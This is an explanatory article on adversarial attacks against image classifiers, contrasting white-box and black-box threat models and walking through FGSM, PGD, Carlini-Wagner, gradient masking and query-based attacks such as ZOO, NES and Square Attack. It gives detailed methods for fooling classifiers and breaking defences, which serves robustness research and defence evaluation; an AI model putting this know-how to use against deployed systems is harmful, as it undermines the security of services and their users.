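# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks, and how surrogate models connect them

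## What the attacker knows: white-box, black-box and the cases between

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer by changing its input, usually so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Research on such attacks against deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, dates from 2014, and image classifiers are still the most widely studied target. The attacker's method depends mainly on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most choose inputs and see the model's answers. Much of the work on black-box attacks is about getting around that limit, often by attacking a different model that the attacker does have.

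### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

Suppose a company trains an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and sells access to it through an API, which lets customers' programs send photographs and receive answers. For a picture of a tabby cat, the company's server returns "tabby cat" with a confidence of 0.90. The model's parameters, the millions of numbers adjusted during training, stay on the server. For an attacker, this classifier is the target model, which papers also call the "victim" or "oracle". Sending one input and receiving its output is one query.

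The model receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. It uses these to compute a confidence value for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest value. A loss function measures the error as a single number. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that confidence is 0.90 and about 2.3 when it is 0.10.

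Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, while an attacker leaves the parameters fixed and changes the picture to increase it. The attacker chooses the changes using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a vector of 150,528 entries, each of which gives the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the picture changes. Computing this gradient exactly requires the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its parameters, which a white-box attacker has but a black-box attacker lacks.

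An untargeted attack adds a change δ to a photograph x with true label y, and succeeds if the classifier f gives any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "fire engine". Targeted attacks are much harder. In both kinds, the attacker usually has a perturbation budget ε, which limits the size of δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common measure of size, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a photographed cat still looks like the same cat. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Some attacks instead search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

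These definitions assume that the change leaves the true label the same, as *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) spells out. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that also organises its subject.) If the attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a fire engine, the classifier is right to answer "fire engine". Evaluations also start from photographs that the model labels correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count towards the attack success rate, the share of attempted adversarial examples that fool it.

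### Threat models and the NIST definitions

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows about the target and can do. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives a typical one. The attacker wants an untargeted adversarial example within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, and can send images to an online API that returns only the top label. The attacker cannot see the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or confidence values. If the API also returned confidence values, the problem would be much easier and other methods would work better.

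The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to standardise the vocabulary. The 2025 edition of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. It calls changing an input to a finished model "evasion" and classes it as a violation of integrity. It classes model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour or parameters through queries, as a compromise of privacy. In practice, one attack often combines the two, since an attacker may extract a copy only to make adversarial examples on it.

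On knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **White-box** attacks assume full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose before training). Few real attackers know this much. The main reason to study the case is to test a model, and any defence added to it, against the worst adversary it could meet.
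- **Black-box** attacks assume minimal knowledge or none. The attacker may be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how its developers trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical, because they use only the interface that ordinary customers use.
- **Gray-box** attacks cover the ground between. The attacker might know the architecture but lack the parameters, or have the parameters but lack the training data, or hold data from the same distribution as the training data.

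NIST (2026) released an initial public draft of a new edition, Special Publication 2400-102, on November 9, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18. The draft focuses on agentic systems (AI that acts on its own over many steps) and still classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its wording may change, so the definitions above come from the 2025 edition, the latest final version.

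The three labels fit adversarial examples imperfectly. An attacker who has stolen the parameters but never saw the training data is gray-box under the NIST wording, yet can compute every gradient. For making adversarial examples, white-box access means knowing the architecture and the parameters. NIST's wording also makes an attacker with data just like the target's gray-box, whereas Suya and colleagues, like most of the attack literature, count the same attacker as black-box.

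Some interfaces don't fit this scheme. A company might return, along with the label, a map of the pixels that most influenced the answer, and one common kind of map shows the gradient itself. The parameters stay hidden, so "white-box" is wrong, but "black-box" understates what the attacker gets, because a gradient can reveal far more than a label does. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), which discusses this case, therefore separates knowledge of the model from what the interface discloses. It describes an attack by six entries: goal, model knowledge, prediction output, access to explanations, auxiliary data and query budget.

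### Four ways in which black-box attacks differ

Suya and colleagues made a comparable scheme for black-box attacks on image classifiers. Two of its four axes concern how the attacker interacts with the target, and the other two concern data the attacker already has.

Attackers differ in whether they can query the model, and how often. Someone writing malware to evade a victim's classifier may be unable to query it, and so gets no feedback before the real attempt. A customer of the image API can query it, adjust the picture and query again, though rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion limit the number of queries. An attacker who has the model on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave (a protected region of the processor that conceals the parameters), can query it without limit. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) divides query access more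 finely, into no queries, a single query, a fixed number k, and no limit.

Black-box systems differ in what they return for each query. A face-recognition tool may report only "match" or "no match", which is label-only feedback. Google's Cloud Vision API chooses among tens of thousands of labels and returns confidence scores for only the most likely few, which is called top-k feedback. Other services return a score for every class. If a small change to the cat picture lowers the confidence in "tabby cat" from 0.90 to 0.88, an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped, while one who sees only labels learns nothing until the label flips. Suya and colleagues found that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded nearly always.

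Attackers differ in how closely their data resemble the target's training data. The images, the labels or both can overlap, and the overlap can be absent, partial or complete. It is complete if the target was trained on a public dataset and the attacker knows which one. An attacker who uses ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, against a medical image classifier has poorly matched data. Suya and colleagues compare the distributions from which the data come, so overlap can be complete even if the attacker doesn't have the same photographs.

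The scheme grades the amount of data an attacker has as either enough to train a useful model or not enough. For example, someone attacking a face-recognition system might have a handful of faces photographed under the same conditions as the training set, which are good data but too few to train a useful model. The boundary between the two grades is vague. Suya and colleagues suggest a threshold, such as the amount of data that lets the attacker train a classifier within a set distance of the target's accuracy, but they don't specify the distance. They also note that few papers test how an attack's success changes with the amount of data.

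Public pretrained models, which someone else has trained and released, make it harder to classify attackers by the data they have. An attacker with no photographs can download a free classifier trained on millions of pictures much like the company's, and so benefit from that data without having any of it. Suya and colleagues deal with this by recording the quantity of data as zero and grading its quality by the data behind the downloaded model. As a result, the part of their map with the most attacks is the one for attackers who cannot query and who have scarce but fully matching data, even though most of those attacks use no data of their own. The rule also requires knowing how the downloaded model's training data compare with the target's, which a researcher can arrange in an experiment but a real attacker would often have to guess. It is also better suited to image research, where good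 public models are plentiful, than to security-critical fields, where there may be nothing suitable to download.

### What the map leaves empty

Suya and colleagues placed 164 attacks, published between 2014 and 2023, on the resulting grid. They found no attacks for 12 of its 24 combinations.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
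| No overlap, too little | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| No overlap, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Partial overlap, too little | studied | none | none | studied |
| Partial overlap, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Complete overlap, too little | studied | studied | none | studied |
| Complete overlap, plenty | studied | studied | none | studied |

The two blank rows are the most surprising, since they describe what a real attacker is likely to have. Few attackers can sample from the company's private training data, but any of them can collect a very large number of somewhat similar photographs from the internet. Newer work does not necessarily address this gap. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), for example, uses pictures of faces to attack classifiers of bird species, and needs as few as 1,000 of them plus some pretrained models. This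 reduces the need for matching data, but leaves open what an attacker could do with a million partly similar pictures.

The top-k column is nearly as empty, although many commercial services return their answers in exactly this form. Only one attack in the survey was designed for it. Suya and colleagues tried to improve on that attack by adapting Square Attack, a strong random-search method that normally needs every score. They ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and showed the attacker only the top class's score. Their version clearly beat the existing attack, but over most of the query range it did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the score. Since more information should help an attacker, the result suggests that this setting lacks good methods, not that top-k answers are safer.

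The same experiment suggests why the gaps have lasted. A method that needs all the scores is hard to adapt to an API that returns only a few. A label-only method works there unchanged but ignores those scores, and nobody knows how much better an attack that used them would do. An empty square is therefore poor evidence that a system in that position is hard to attack.

### Three routes, and three standards for a copy

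An attacker without the parameters has three broad routes to an adversarial example. The first is to query the target directly, altering the image step by step and using the answers to choose each change. The second is to attack a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds, and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. The surrogate may be a public model or one that the attacker has trained on the target's answers. The third is to calculate the target's parameters from its answers. Both a surrogate and a recovered model let the attacker compute gradients locally, but a trained surrogate only approximates the target, whereas parameter recovery, where it works, gives white-box access to the target itself.

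How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for, as the blog post *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (2020) argues. The post discusses *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which set out the standards now in use and distinguished theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job without paying for the data and the engineers, so the measure is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true label. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to study the target's weaknesses and needs fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong.

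A more accurate copy can have lower fidelity. Suppose the company's classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test photographs right. One copy gets 940 right but gives the same answer as the original on only 870, so its accuracy is 94% and its fidelity 87%. Another copy gets 885 right and matches the original on 980, including 95 of the original's mistakes, so its accuracy is 88.5% and its fidelity 98%. The first copy is more useful to the thief because it is more accurate. For someone planning an attack, the second is probably the better surrogate because it reproduces more of the original's errors.

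Functional equivalence, the strictest standard, requires the copy to give the same output as the target on every possible input. Perfect fidelity on a test set is a weaker standard, because the test set contains ordinary photographs and the copy may still differ from the target on adversarial examples. Functional equivalence does not require identical parameters, since swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs. Parameter recovery therefore aims to find the parameters up to rearrangements of this kind, which is enough for an attacker to compute the target's gradients.

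An attacker who only wants adversarial examples may not need a high-fidelity surrogate. Suya and colleagues argue that the surrogate has to share the target's vulnerabilities, and that this should be easier than matching the target's predictions everywhere, because researchers believe that adversarial examples occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. They did not test this. If they are right, a fidelity score measured on ordinary photographs could understate how useful a surrogate is to an attacker.

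## White-box attacks: computing the perturbation from the model's gradients

An attacker who has the architecture and parameters can run the image classifier on their own computer and compute gradients through backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation that developers also use in training. The attacker also needs to know about any processing around the model. If the company's server shrinks each photograph before classifying it, the shrinking may remove a change computed for the full-size picture. An added defence can also make the change ineffective, so researchers usually assume that a white-box attacker knows the defence too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers that a randomised defence draws when it runs.

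The search for a good change rests on two more assumptions. The first is that the gradients are usable, meaning that a small step along them raises the loss. The second is that attackers can make as many trials as they like, since trials on their own machine take little compute and nobody else sees them. Athalye and colleagues object to threat models that cap the number of attack steps. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

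### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack uses a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as linear near the photograph. Write J(x) for the loss on photograph x with its true label, and g for the gradient at x. For a small change δ, a first-order expansion gives

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

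The attacker wants the largest possible sum, but no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. Each term contains only one entry of δ, so the attacker can choose the entries separately: +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. In short,

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Only the signs matter because an ℓ∞ budget charges nothing for changing more pixels. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along g itself.) For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

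Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. This ε allows large changes, though people can still read the digits. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, and a linear classifier misclassified 99.9%.

### What the gradient is worth

A linear model shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the signs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the model multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, and a positive total means "cat". The budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

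An attacker who knows the weights moves every number by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, so all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. An attacker without the weights can only choose each direction at random. Most of the contributions then cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is √3,072 ≈ 55 times a single contribution, or about 0.017. The informed attack therefore has about 55 times the effect, even though both attacks change each number by the same amount. If the cat picture started with a score of 0.5, the informed attacker would easily flip the answer, while the random one would need a shift of nearly 29 standard deviations.

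The advantage is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size. For a 224-by-224 color photograph, which has 150,528 inputs, it is about 388. Black-box attacks are largely attempts to recover part of this advantage by using the target's outputs or another model.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the analogy holds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the small regions within which a network is exactly linear. The fast gradient sign direction crossed more of these regions than a random direction did, which the paper takes to refute the linear explanation of adversarial examples. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the score for the attacker's chosen class rises almost linearly from a picture to its adversarial version, with a correlation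 above 0.9. The findings are compatible, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight overall. One gradient therefore gives an attacker a useful direction, but not necessarily the best one.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the original photograph for the whole distance ε, although the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

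xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under the ℓ∞ norm, projecting just means clipping each value. Take a pixel value of 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so that anything from 92 to 108 is allowed. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 105. A step takes the value to 107 and another to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes down again.

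The random start matters because the attack climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and another start might lead to a higher one. The attacker can run the attack many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different peaks, often far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD. Their experiments can't rule out a few isolated higher peaks, and the conjecture is of little use if the gradients are unreliable.

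The same work describes attack and defence with one formula. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the loss, and the developer looks for the parameters that minimise this maximum, averaged over the data. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, is an attempt to solve both problems together.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss. Carlini and Wagner instead fix the label they want and look for the smallest change that produces it. For the ℓ2 norm, they minimise

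‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Here Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the model's final softmax step turns into confidence values. Suppose the cat photograph has a logit of 12 for "tabby cat" and 3 for the target t, "fire engine". If no other class scores higher than 12, f is 9, and it reaches zero when the "fire engine" logit equals the highest of the others. The constant κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed every other logit. At κ = 0 any lead is enough, while a larger value gives an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

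The constant c balances the two goals. If c is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and misses the target label, and if it is too large, the search changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore try 20 values of c by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. They also write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so they can search over w without constraints.

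When Carlini and Wagner put confidence values instead of logits into the same margin formula, with randomly chosen target labels, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 44%. When a model assigns nearly all its confidence to one label, softmax is almost flat, so the gradient of a confidence value is close to zero even if the logits are changing steadily.

All three attacks require access to the model's architecture, parameters, preprocessing and any defence, because the gradient has to pass through all of them. They differ in how much they rely on the gradients and on being able to make repeated attempts.

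| Attack | Where it needs usable gradients | Local trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign method | At the original picture | One step |
| Projected gradient descent | Along the whole path | Often hundreds of steps or more, from several starts |
| Carlini-Wagner | Along the whole path | Up to 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c |

The extra work produces very small perturbations. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which nobody could see. They also broke defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on softened confidence values from a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded every time. Adversarial examples made on an undefended model also transferred to the defended one.

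### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. Suppose the company rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no gradient to follow and returns nearly the same picture it started with. A tester with full white-box access would measure near-perfect robustness, although the underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before.

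Athalye and colleagues checked how common gradient masking was among nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

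Some of the seven defences contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Against these, the attackers ran the picture forward through the real defence and model, so the loss was correct. On the backward pass, they passed the gradient through the rounding step as if the step had done nothing. This is a fair approximation because the defence has to leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged, or the classifier would stop recognising them. Each update to the picture is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more updates. For other steps, the attacker can use the gradient of any smooth function that resembles the real one. The replacement must be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became many times less effective or failed.

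Other defences made random changes, such as resizing the picture differently each time. A gradient computed for one random choice is of little use for the next, so the attackers averaged over many. The resizing defence's designers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible, but such an attack reduced the model's accuracy to zero. A third group of defences ran the picture through such a long computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large on the way back. Here too, attackers could usually get a usable gradient by substituting a simpler computation.

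| Defence | Accuracy under its designers' strongest attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding pixel values as rows of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing the picture or rebuilding it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the pixel-coding defence had lowered the model's real robustness while raising its test score. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training.

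Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an attack with no limit sometimes fails, even though the attacker could replace the whole picture. The most useful sign for comparing white-box and black-box attacks is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means that the white-box test was poor. The pixel-coding paper had already reported such a result, with adversarial examples made on another model cutting accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

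### Robustness testing in 2025 and 2026

PGD remains the usual starting point, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that each new gradient attack beats its predecessors in experiments that differ in their settings and number of calls to the model, so the reported gains tend to be too optimistic. They released a common benchmark to make the comparisons fair. Fair comparisons also matter for evaluating defences, because testing a defence with a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is.

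Masking also still occurs. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses a label and receives a reward if it is right. For a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by two or three points. But adversarial examples made on a conventionally trained model still fooled the new one. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training makes the gradients small and unstable but does not remove the adversarial examples. This counts as masking under the 2018 checklist, and they detected it because they tested with transferred examples as well as gradient attacks.

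They then combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined model's accuracy under a stronger version of PGD was 36%, compared with 25% for adversarial training alone. Gradient masking could again explain some of that gap, since the training method is known to disrupt gradients. The combined model also did best against transferred examples and a query-only attack, which is better evidence that it is more robust.

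### Why defenders assume the attacker has everything

Most companies keep their models' parameters private, so testing against an attacker who has them needs some justification. One comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. The analogy with machine learning is loose, because a developer could say that the parameters are the key. Athalye and colleagues allow for secret parameters, but they think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. Parameters make a poor key, though, because every answer the model gives reveals something about them. They are also harder to replace. A bank can replace a leaked key in seconds, whereas a company with a leaked model has to train another, which may well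 share the old one's weaknesses.

Carlini and Wagner call white-box access a "conservative and realistic assumption". It is realistic because an attacker without the parameters can compute gradients on a surrogate instead, and conservative because a model that withstood every white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack with the same perturbation budget. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks. Testing only transfer attacks would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by more than 18 percentage points. Even the 46% is only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack could lower it, and guaranteeing a level of robustness would require a proof.

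In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who include practitioners at Meta and Norton's research group, argue that this worst case is far from what criminals do. Their argument is mainly economic. An attacker picks the cheapest method that works, and a company should spend its defence budget on the attacks it is likely to meet. They add that an attacker faces a whole system, not just a model. Facebook's spam defences, for example, check for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity before any classifier judges the content, and a blocked spammer cannot tell which check failed.

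Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them to collect 100 that might be adversarial examples. They found blurred, cropped or stretched logos, altered company names and pages with no logo. Phishers have used these tricks for decades, and none of them requires gradients. The researchers admit they can't be sure how the attackers made any given page.

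The sample is also biased towards their conclusion, because it contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. Gradient attacks often produce wrong answers with high confidence, as on MNIST, and the researchers would never have seen a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. The study is therefore weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare, though it is good evidence that simple tricks are common.

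The case is stronger where outsiders can neither see nor query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for network intrusion detection, where tight constraints on the inputs also prevent an attacker from changing them freely. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) extends the economic argument to most businesses and recommends reducing the risk by changing the system's design.

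Apruzzese and colleagues do not want researchers to give up white-box tests, and they accept that it is appropriate in research to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They also print an exchange from July 2022 in which much of the dispute already appears. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied malware attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. He expected Sophos to block most published methods within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, who helped found the field, replied that the work was meant to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, are much less secure than others, and not to defeat a full antivirus product.

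White-box access is also less rare than the slogan suggests. Some developers publish their models, and Apruzzese and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 survey of mobile apps in which 41% of the apps that used machine learning left the model unprotected. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who doesn't compute gradients, but tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. Such an attacker would presumably need more trials, but is looking for the same adversarial examples.

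## Black-box attacks by query: estimating gradients and following the decision boundary

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute its gradient directly, but can estimate it if the model returns confidence scores. The attacker slightly changes one pixel value at a time, sends each altered picture to the model and records how much the score changes. The obstacle is the number of queries this takes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai's image-screening API, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Much of the research since then has aimed to reduce the number of queries.

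### Finite differences and ZOO

Let f(x) be a loss that the attacker calculates from the returned scores. The slope for the i-th number in the picture is approximately

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ is a picture with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If the loss is 3.00002 after raising a pixel value by 0.0001 and 2.99998 after lowering it by the same amount, the slope is 0.00004 / 0.0002 = 0.2. This method of estimating slopes is called finite differences.

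Inception-v3, an image classifier used in many of these experiments, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, each made up of 268,203 numbers. Estimating the full gradient takes two queries per number, or 536,406 in total, whereas a white-box attacker computes it with one backward pass. A hundred steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) would take more than 53 million queries and cost about $129,000 at Clarifai's price.

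*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids computing the whole gradient. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attack picks 128 of the image's pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, two for each, updates those values and picks again. Each step changes little of the image, but the attacker can take about 2,095 steps with the queries needed for one full gradient.

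ZOO further reduces the number of queries on large images by searching for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it to full size. This leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust, each controlling a patch about nine pixels wide. If the patches are too coarse to fool the model, the attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. It also uses more of its queries on regions where it has already made large changes, which are usually near the main object.

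The Carlini-Wagner attack computes its loss from logits, but an API returns confidence values, so ZOO takes their logarithms. Softmax divides every class's exponentiated logit by the same sum, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-confidence from another. The result equals the difference between the two logits, so the attacker can recover the Carlini-Wagner margin without seeing inside the model, provided that the API returns enough decimal places.

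Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on 150 ImageNet pictures with a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. The untargeted attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of them, with perturbations about three times as large in ℓ2 norm as those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. For a targeted attack, they chose one hard image, a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the model label it "grand piano", which started with a confidence of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the gradual move to finer perturbations. A targeted attack on a large model was therefore possible with scores alone, but few attackers would make millions of queries for one image.

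### Random directions in opposite pairs

An attacker can also change every pixel at once, in a random pattern, and measure the slope along that pattern. Ilyas and colleagues do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising functions without derivatives. The estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where F is the score the attacker wants to raise, u₁ to uₙ are random patterns of Gaussian noise, and σ sets how strongly the attacker applies them. Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope of F along one pattern. A pattern that raises the score enters the sum with a positive weight, and one that lowers it enters reversed. Trying each pattern in both directions cancels the part of the score that has nothing to do with the pattern, which would otherwise swamp the small differences.

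Averaged over enough patterns, ĝ points along the true gradient. With few patterns it is noisy, because each one also brings in changes that have no effect on the score. A noisy estimate can still be useful, as in the linear "cat" model from the white-box section, which has 3,072 inputs and a starting score of 0.5. With 25 pairs, or 50 queries, the estimate has the right sign for only about 54% of the inputs, but following it still lowers the score by about 0.07 on average, four times the typical random shift. With 1,600 pairs, the estimate has the right sign for about 76% of the inputs, and the score falls by 0.51, which is enough to change the answer. That takes 3,200 queries, compared with 6,144 for finite differences.

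Ilyas and colleagues take a PGD step after every 50 queries, while the gradient estimate is still rough, and carry over part of the previous steps' direction so that some of the noise cancels. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 pictures, randomly chosen target labels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods such as ZOO, but they did not compare it with ZOO directly, because ZOO minimises the ℓ2 length of the change instead of keeping to an ℓ∞ budget.

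The method depends on the score changing smoothly with the picture. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the NES attack worked better on some target networks than others, and suggested that the gradient estimate becomes unstable when a network's outputs are less smooth.

### Square Attack: random search without a gradient

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. It repeatedly tries a random change to the picture, queries the target and keeps the change only if it reduces the true label's lead over the next-best label. Genetic algorithms, covered in the next section, also work without gradients but keep a population of candidate pictures.

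Random search over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would be slow if the changes were small and scattered, so Square Attack makes each change large and compact. Under an ℓ∞ budget, successful perturbations tend to use the whole budget, so the attack keeps nearly every pixel value exactly ε above or below the original. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel within it to +ε or −ε. At this image size, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule to three pixels by the end of a 10,000-query run.

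The attack uses squares because of how convolutional networks process pictures. The first layer slides a small filter across the picture, and a change affects the filter's output most when it fills the whole window the filter covers. For a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. With a 3-by-3 filter and a patch of 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3-by-12 strip contains 10, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none.

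Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each choice contributes, using untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Changing squares with one sign per colour channel took 73, and rectangles took 93. All of these versions fooled the model on every picture, so the shape affected only the number of queries. On a third network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. These numbers are far below those for NES, but much of the difference comes from the task, because an untargeted attacker can accept any of 999 wrong labels.

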